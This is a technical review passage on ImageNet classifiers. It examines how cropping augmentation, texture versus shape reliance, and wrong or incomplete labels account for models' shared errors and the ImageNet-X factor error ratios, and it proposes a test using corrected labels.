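Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain how cropping can lower accuracy on some classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show little more than a wheel but keep the label "car". The network learns to label such pictures "car", so its accuracy on the class "wheel" drops. Changing the augmentation for wheels doesn't fix this, because the misleading examples come from the cars. An earlier group had augmented only the classes that benefited, and accuracy on the others fell anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the augmentation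 for classes, like "car", that the network had begun to predict for images of other classes. This raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

They measured accuracy rather than error ratios, so the arithmetic above does not explain the losses they found. For each class, they compared a ResNet-50's best accuracy at any cropping strength with its accuracy at the strongest cropping. Under ImageNet's recorded labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 percentage points. When the photographs were relabelled to count any plausible class as correct, the number fell to 37. Accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 63% to 47% under the recorded labels, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

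Even the count of 37 classes may be too high. Each class has 50 validation photographs, so a 4-point difference is only two photographs, and the best of several settings will look good partly through luck. Still, cropping evidently lowers accuracy for some classes, though fewer than the original labels suggest.

### Cue-conflict images and CLIP's shape bias

Mistakes on photographs marked for texture are only weak evidence that a network relies on texture, because the objects in them may differ in other ways too. A shorn sheep, for example, also has a different outline.

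Cue-conflict images test this reliance more directly. Robert Geirhos, who later led the paper on shortcut learning, introduced them with another group of colleagues. Software repaints a picture of one object with the surface of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. A network that answers "boat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "chair" has followed the texture. Other answers do not count:

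shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Geirhos and his colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, whereas people mostly followed shape.

Tu and colleagues found a stronger shape bias in zero-shot CLIP models than in models trained on ImageNet, including CLIP models with convolutional image networks. They then fine-tuned two CLIP models on ImageNet in several ways:

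| Training after CLIP | Shape bias, ViT-B/32 | Shape bias, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp (learned prompts) | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the network to choose among 1,000 class labels. Contrastive fine-tuning uses the same photographs but keeps CLIP's method of matching images with text, and it preserved nearly all of the shape bias. Tu and colleagues infer that ImageNet's photographs are probably not the main cause of the drop in shape bias after ordinary fine-tuning, and that the link between images and text helps maintain shape bias. Contrastive fine-tuning may also preserve shape bias because it changes the network less.

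Better accuracy can come with a greater preference for texture. In all seven pairs of CLIP models that differed in fine-tuning resolution, the model with the higher resolution had a lower shape bias. For one pair of ViT-B/32 models, raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels increased ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but reduced shape bias from 0.45 to 0.33. Higher-resolution images contain more surface detail, which may make texture a more useful cue.

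These results fit the ImageNet-X finding that fine-tuned CLIP models do worse on texture, relative to their overall accuracy, than zero-shot ones, although the removal of naming mistakes through fine-tuning could also explain it. A stronger shape bias does not make texture easy, since zero-shot CLIP models still had their highest error ratio on texture.

### A texture-debiased network on household photographs

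If reliance on texture causes mistakes on unusual textures, reducing it should prevent some of them. Gustafson and colleagues tried this on their labelled Dollar Street photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had learned from pictures repainted with random textures, a method that Geirhos and his colleagues had proposed for making texture less useful as a clue to the class. These are the top-5 accuracies:

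| Photographs | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Texture-debiased ResNet-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2% | 33.0% | +0.8 |
| Marked for texture, low income | 25.2% | 29.3% | +4.1 |
| Marked for texture, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% | +3.0 |
| Marked for texture, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% | +0.6 |

Every difference is in the expected direction, and the gain on low-income texture photographs is five times the overall gain. But that larger gain could be chance, because the group is small. If the labelled photographs have the same mix of incomes as the paper's table of image counts, the group contains about 250 photographs, and the 4.1-point gain is about ten of them. The margin of error would be roughly 8 points either way for two separate samples, and somewhat less here because both networks were tested on the same photographs.

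Most of the overall improvement came from photographs not marked for texture. The debiased network classified about 110 more photographs correctly than the ordinary one. If accuracy rose by 4.1 points across all of the roughly 660 photographs marked for texture, they would account for only about 27 of those. Repainting may have helped as a general form of augmentation, since it also changes colours and small details. Gustafson and colleagues do not give results for low-income photographs not marked for texture, so it is unclear whether texture photographs gained more than others from the same homes.

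Style transfer, a similar kind of repainting, also helped little with texture on OOD-CV-v2. Together, the two experiments suggest that reducing texture reliance helps a little at most, though neither tested whether more debiasing would help more.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape but still recognise ordinary objects well without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that cue-conflict images cannot distinguish between preferring a cue and needing it. They also object that the borrowed "texture" in the original experiment carried colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which made it the stronger signal. They add that people answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

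Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a handle. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and turning the picture grey removed colour. They used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad categories and also tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept:

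| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 performed much better with smoothed textures than with a 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. CLIP came closest to the human results. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the 6×6 shuffle without changing its architecture, so training can greatly change which cues a network needs. Modern training may also have given the network practice with similar distortions, because some augmentations cover or replace blocks of a picture.

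The comparison between cues is less reliable than the comparison between networks because the alterations differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of measured texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of measured shape. Shuffling may have reduced the network's performance more simply because it removed more of the shape than smoothing did of the texture.

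Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described each picture with hand-designed measurements of detail and colour, and found the combinations that best separated the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. For any set of pictures, they then calculated *J*, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is:

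damage = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original)

If *J* falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to reduce texture and a warping grid to distort shape, each at many strengths. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape under these alterations, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

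Matching the damage is probably not the main reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues had replaced both the smoothing filter and the shuffled grid, and in their initial test, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse with blur than with warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping. Only EfficientNet did better with blur, keeping 75% of its accuracy with blur and 73% with warping.

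Blur also removes fine edges, which are part of local shape. On one measure of edge preservation, blurred pictures scored 57% of the original value, so a network that relied entirely on the outline of an ear could do badly on them. Warping has the opposite weakness, since it bends the ear but keeps its edges continuous. Shuffling cuts through ears and creates false edges between the pieces. The three alterations therefore test slightly different things, though all are described as tests of "shape" or "texture".

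Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage scale on only 800 pictures, with up to 512 measurements per picture, then used the same pictures to calculate the original *J*. Some of that separation is therefore likely to be accidental, and an alteration could destroy that part without removing anything a network uses. The scale corrects for some differences in strength, but it cannot show whether texture or local shape matters more.

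### When a labelled factor is the cause

The suppression tests also measure something different from ImageNet-X. They show whether a network can recognise an ordinary sheep when its wool is hard to see. A network might do that from the outline and still misclassify a sheep whose wool is missing and whose skin looks like a pig's. A network that relies mostly on shape can therefore make many mistakes on unusual textures and have a high error ratio for texture.

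The augmentation results show even more clearly that factor names can be misleading. Cropping changed the ratio for pattern and blur changed the ratio for subcategory, although neither augmentation was aimed at those factors. These changes are partly arithmetic, but the photographs in a factor group also share other properties, so a network can improve on "subcategory" without learning anything new about breeds or types.

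Training can change a model's error profile, and the effect of cropping on partial views is good evidence that training with a factor makes it easier. For texture, the missing experiment is to train networks with the same overall accuracy but different reliance on texture, then compare their error rates on texture photographs and on other photographs of the same classes. If reliance on texture causes the mistakes, the gap between the two error rates should shrink as that reliance falls.

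## How far wrong labels explain the shared weaknesses

Wrong labels in the test set may account for part of the weakness that models share. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues treated ImageNet's recorded labels as a model's answers and scored them against ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the validation photographs. The recorded labels were least accurate on the same factors on which the best models do worst. They call this a potential explanation for the models' weaknesses, but they show the result only in a chart, without giving the numbers.

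The procedure behind the ReaL labels accounts for some of this agreement. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) produced them by having people label the photographs on which six accurate models disagreed, according to a summary by Peychev and colleagues. If all six models agreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed it. ReaL therefore finds wrong labels mainly on photographs that are hard for models, so a comparison with ReaL will tend to show wrong labels and model errors on the same photographs.

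### How a wrong label can cause a tick

ImageNet's organisers asked crowd workers to confirm a proposed class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a stricter check on 10,000 of the photographs, in which annotators chose the right classes from a list of candidates. Confirming a class is easier to get wrong than choosing from a list, because someone asked whether a picture shows a kuvasz may well say yes to a Great Pyrenees, which is also a large white dog.

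An ImageNet-X annotator would then compare the Great Pyrenees with three typical kuvaszes and have good reason to tick "subcategory". The wrong label causes the tick, and a model that correctly answers "Great Pyrenees" is marked wrong on a photograph ticked for subcategory. A wrong label can produce ticks for shape and texture in the same way, as with the clay pots that Dollar Street files under refrigerators. A wrong label matters less for pose and background, which annotators ticked on most photographs anyway.

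In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found exact copies of 797 validation photographs in the training set, each with a label that conflicts with its validation label. Most of these photographs show either several objects or a class that is hard to tell from similar ones. A ResNet-50 scored 26.9% on them, compared with 76.0% on the whole validation set. When any correct class counted, it scored 80.1%, not far below its 84.8% on the whole set. Removing the copies from its training raised the 26.9% only to 40.2%, so most of the apparent failure came from the choice of label rather than from the model having learned the conflicting one.

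When a photograph shows several objects, the recorded label is usually incomplete rather than wrong. In ReImageNet, the new set of labels by Volkov and colleagues, the recorded class is missing from 8.3% of the photographs with several labels and 8.8% of those with one. Having several objects therefore doesn't make the recorded label more likely to be wrong, but it does mean that a model can give more correct answers that are marked wrong.

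Most of the difficulty with photographs that have several labels disappears when any correct answer counts. EVA-02, a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, scores 91.1% on these photographs and 91.5% on those with one label. EfficientNetV2 scores 87.2% and 88.8%. This lenient scoring could hide a real problem with crowded scenes, though, because a photograph of four objects has at least four right answers.

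Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, used a stricter method on 315 models. If a photograph had three valid labels, they compared those labels with the model's three highest-scoring classes. Models lose 11 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set, but the gap was much smaller under this scoring. Some of the apparent weakness on new photographs therefore came from scoring each photograph with only one label.

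### What wrong labels alone would do to an error ratio

Suppose that 5% of all recorded labels are wrong, but 12% of those on texture photographs. A perfect recogniser, which always names the true class, would lose points on exactly these photographs. Now add real mistakes, spread evenly so that texture is no harder than anything else:

| Real mistakes | Measured error, all photographs | Measured error, texture | Error ratio for texture |
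|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12% | 2.4 |
| 5 points | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 20 points | 25% | 32% | 1.3 |

None of these models has any difficulty with texture, but all have a ratio above 1. The ratio also grows as the models improve, because better models make fewer real mistakes to dilute the effect of the wrong labels.

The published texture ratios do not follow this pattern. ResNet-50 has an overall error rate of 24% and a texture ratio of 2.48, so its error rate on texture photographs is about 36 points higher than its overall rate. If wrong labels caused the whole increase, they should also add about 36 points for the more accurate ViT, whose overall error rate is 16%. ViT's ratio would then be about 3.2, but the published ratio is 2.1. With 283 texture photographs, the margin of error is about 0.35 on each of these ViT ratios, which is too small to explain the difference.

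Wrong labels could still explain up to about half of ResNet-50's excess errors on texture, provided that they raise both models' error rates on texture equally. The ViT's error rate on texture is about 18 points above its overall rate, and ResNet-50's is 36 points above. If wrong labels caused the ViT's whole gap, they would also account for 18 of ResNet-50's 36 points. The other 18 would have to come from a real weakness of ResNet-50 that the ViT does not share.

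### Photographs that all supervised models get wrong

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often model mistakes coincide with wrong labels. It ran 103 public classifiers on the validation set and checked the set's labels against ReImageNet. According to ReImageNet, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Images with wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes, 28% of a ResNet-50's and 42% of those made by the most accurate of 66 supervised models.

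We can treat a wrong label as another factor by dividing these shares by 11.1%, which gives error ratios of 1.6, 2.5 and 3.8. For ResNet-50, a wrong label is about as strongly associated with mistakes as an unusual texture is. The ratio rises with accuracy, as expected from the invented example.

The share is higher still among mistakes that models have in common. All 66 supervised models, both convolutional networks and transformers, get 1,892 photographs wrong. ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of these:

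- 61% have a wrong label.
- Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.
- Only 11%, or 204 photographs, show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models names.

The share of wrong labels is even higher according to ReaL, at 69%. On ImageNetV2, all 66 models get the same 726 photographs wrong, and a separate human relabelling found that 67% of these are mislabelled. Agreement among many models is therefore poor evidence of a shared visual weakness unless someone has checked the labels.

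Guo repeated the analysis with 22 zero-shot image-text models and 14 models pretrained on very large datasets. A curve fitted to the supervised models predicted the share of wrong labels among the joint failures of these two groups to within 2.4 percentage points on average. This share therefore follows much the same pattern in all three groups.

Some shared failures remain after the labels have been checked. At least 50 of the 66 supervised models get 5,735 photographs wrong, and 444 of these show only the recorded class according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. The 36 models from the other two groups, which were not used to select the photographs, average 44% accuracy on the 444 and 79% on the whole validation set. Photographs that most supervised models get wrong thus tend to be hard for image-text models too, even when the label is right. Guo does not sort the 444 by factor, so it is unclear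 how many have an unusual texture or a blocked object.

ImageNet-A, the early collection of photographs that fool a ResNet-50, also has fairly few wrong labels. One annotator, who saw no model's answers, judged 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, although they could decide on only 140 of 200 photographs. Its makers chose the final photographs by hand, which probably removed many wrong labels. The labels are much worse in ImageNet-Hard, a newer set of photographs that a CLIP model could not classify. About 32% of its pictures from ImageNet have no correct label.

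### Reviewing the best models' mistakes one by one

Vasudevan and colleagues examined the mistakes of a vision transformer with 89.5% top-1 accuracy. They used 20,000 validation photographs for which earlier reviewers had recorded every class they accepted. The model's answer matched none of the accepted classes for 676 photographs. A panel of five then dismissed 298 of these apparent mistakes because the model was right, the case was unclear or the recorded label was faulty.

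The panel rated about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes (155 photographs) as major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes. A model with 89.5% accuracy makes about 2,100 ordinary top-1 mistakes on 20,000 photographs, so only about 7% of these would be major.

The panel attributed 78% of the 378 mistakes to confusion between similar classes and only 8% to an unusual example of the class, the category closest to the ImageNet-X factors. The 8% may understate the role of unusual photographs, because the panel assigned each mistake to only one category, and an odd pose can cause a model to confuse two similar breeds.

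Very different models shared a small group of clear failures. On 68 photographs, at least three of four models made a major mistake, and one of the four was a zero-shot model. But a fine-tuned version of CoCa, an image-text model that was not used to choose the photographs, got 42 of the 68 right.

Peychev and colleagues' software for sorting mistakes assigned the same category as the panel in 73% of the cases that both could explain. Across their 962 models, up to 60% of a model's top-1 mistakes came from naming another object in the photograph that the recorded label leaves out. This share rose with accuracy, which again fits the arithmetic, since real mistakes disappear faster than those that come from labels.

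However, wrong labels probably don't fully explain why models fail alike. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an experiment with 16 classes of ImageNet photographs in which convolutional networks' mistakes were remarkably consistent with one another, but overlapped with people's mistakes only slightly more than chance would predict. Wrong labels should be rare with so few classes, and they would make correct answers count as mistakes for people as well as networks.

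### How reliable the corrections are

Correcting the labels raises some models' measured accuracy much more than others'. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* relabelled 31,250 photographs from 625 classes, leaving out most animals that only experts can tell apart. The accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal language model, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and the weakest multimodal model gained 10.8 points. EVA-02's accuracy barely changed, going from 90.1% to 90.0%.

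EVA-02 gained nothing because it often repeats the wrong label. The rate can be calculated from each model's accuracy under the old labels, the new labels and both at once, all of which the paper reports. On the 2,972 photographs that show another ImageNet class instead of the recorded one, EVA-02 gives the recorded class 61% of the time and GPT-4o 38% of the time. EVA-02 was trained on photographs with much the same labelling errors, such as the wrong name for a certain kind of snake.

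This complicates the estimate for texture. A wrong label doesn't raise a model's measured error rate if the model has learned to repeat it. If the ViT repeats wrong labels more often than ResNet-50 does, that partly explains its lower error rate on texture, and wrong labels could explain more than half of ResNet-50's result.

GPT-4o's 38% may also mean that some of the corrections are wrong. The researchers showed annotators photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels and had them choose from several unattributed answers. In about half of the single-label cases, the annotators replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or kept both.

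The latest relabelling has similar problems. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 photographs to which ReImageNet had assigned no class. They confirmed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes, found an ImageNet class in 962 and could not settle the other 980. Even among the 474 that ReImageNet had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 did show one. In 55% of the 655, the subject is a close relative of the recorded class, such as another breed or a related species. An ImageNet-X annotator could easily have ticked "subcategory" for these.

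ReaL and ReImageNet often differ on which labels are wrong. Guo counts 9,858 recorded labels that at least one of them marks as wrong, but only 3,008 that both do. Any estimate of how much wrong labels explain therefore depends on which corrections a researcher trusts.

### One weakness that survives corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues come closest to measuring a factor with corrected labels. Their label for toys, drawings and other imitations, which they call renditions, is similar to the ImageNet-X factor style but covers many more photographs. Their accuracies on photographs with one valid label give these error ratios:

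| Model | Error rate, all single-label photographs | Error rate, 410 renditions | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 11.2% | 21.0% | 1.9 |
| DINOv3 | 11.0% | 18.3% | 1.7 |
| EVA-02 | 8.5% | 12.7% | 1.5 |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.1% | 24.4% | 1.1 |

The margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.4, so GPT-5.4 may have no particular trouble with renditions. The first three models very likely do, and errors in ImageNet's original labels cannot be the reason, because the scoring did not use those labels. All ten models did worse on renditions, but the drops for the three multimodal language models are small enough to be due to chance. The weakness therefore seems real but not equally shared.

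### A test that would separate labels from weaknesses

None of these studies recalculates the ImageNet-X error ratios with corrected labels. Swapping in the new labels would not be enough, because the ticks depend on the old ones. If a photograph is relabelled from kuvasz to Great Pyrenees, its subcategory tick still describes how it differs from three kuvaszes. The safer method is to keep only the photographs that both ReaL and ReImageNet confirm as showing the recorded class and no other.

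If wrong labels caused the high texture ratio, the ratio should fall close to 1 on the remaining photographs. If the weakness is real, the ratio should rise slightly, because models are more accurate on clean photographs and ratios tend to rise with accuracy. An unchanged ratio would therefore suggest that wrong labels contributed to the high ratio.

There are probably enough photographs to try this for texture. Annotators ticked texture on 878 photographs, and if half of them passed the check, a ratio of 2 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 for a model with 92% accuracy. They ticked object blocking on 219. If half of those passed, the margin would be about 0.9, so it would be hard to distinguish a ratio of 2 from 1 without new photographs.
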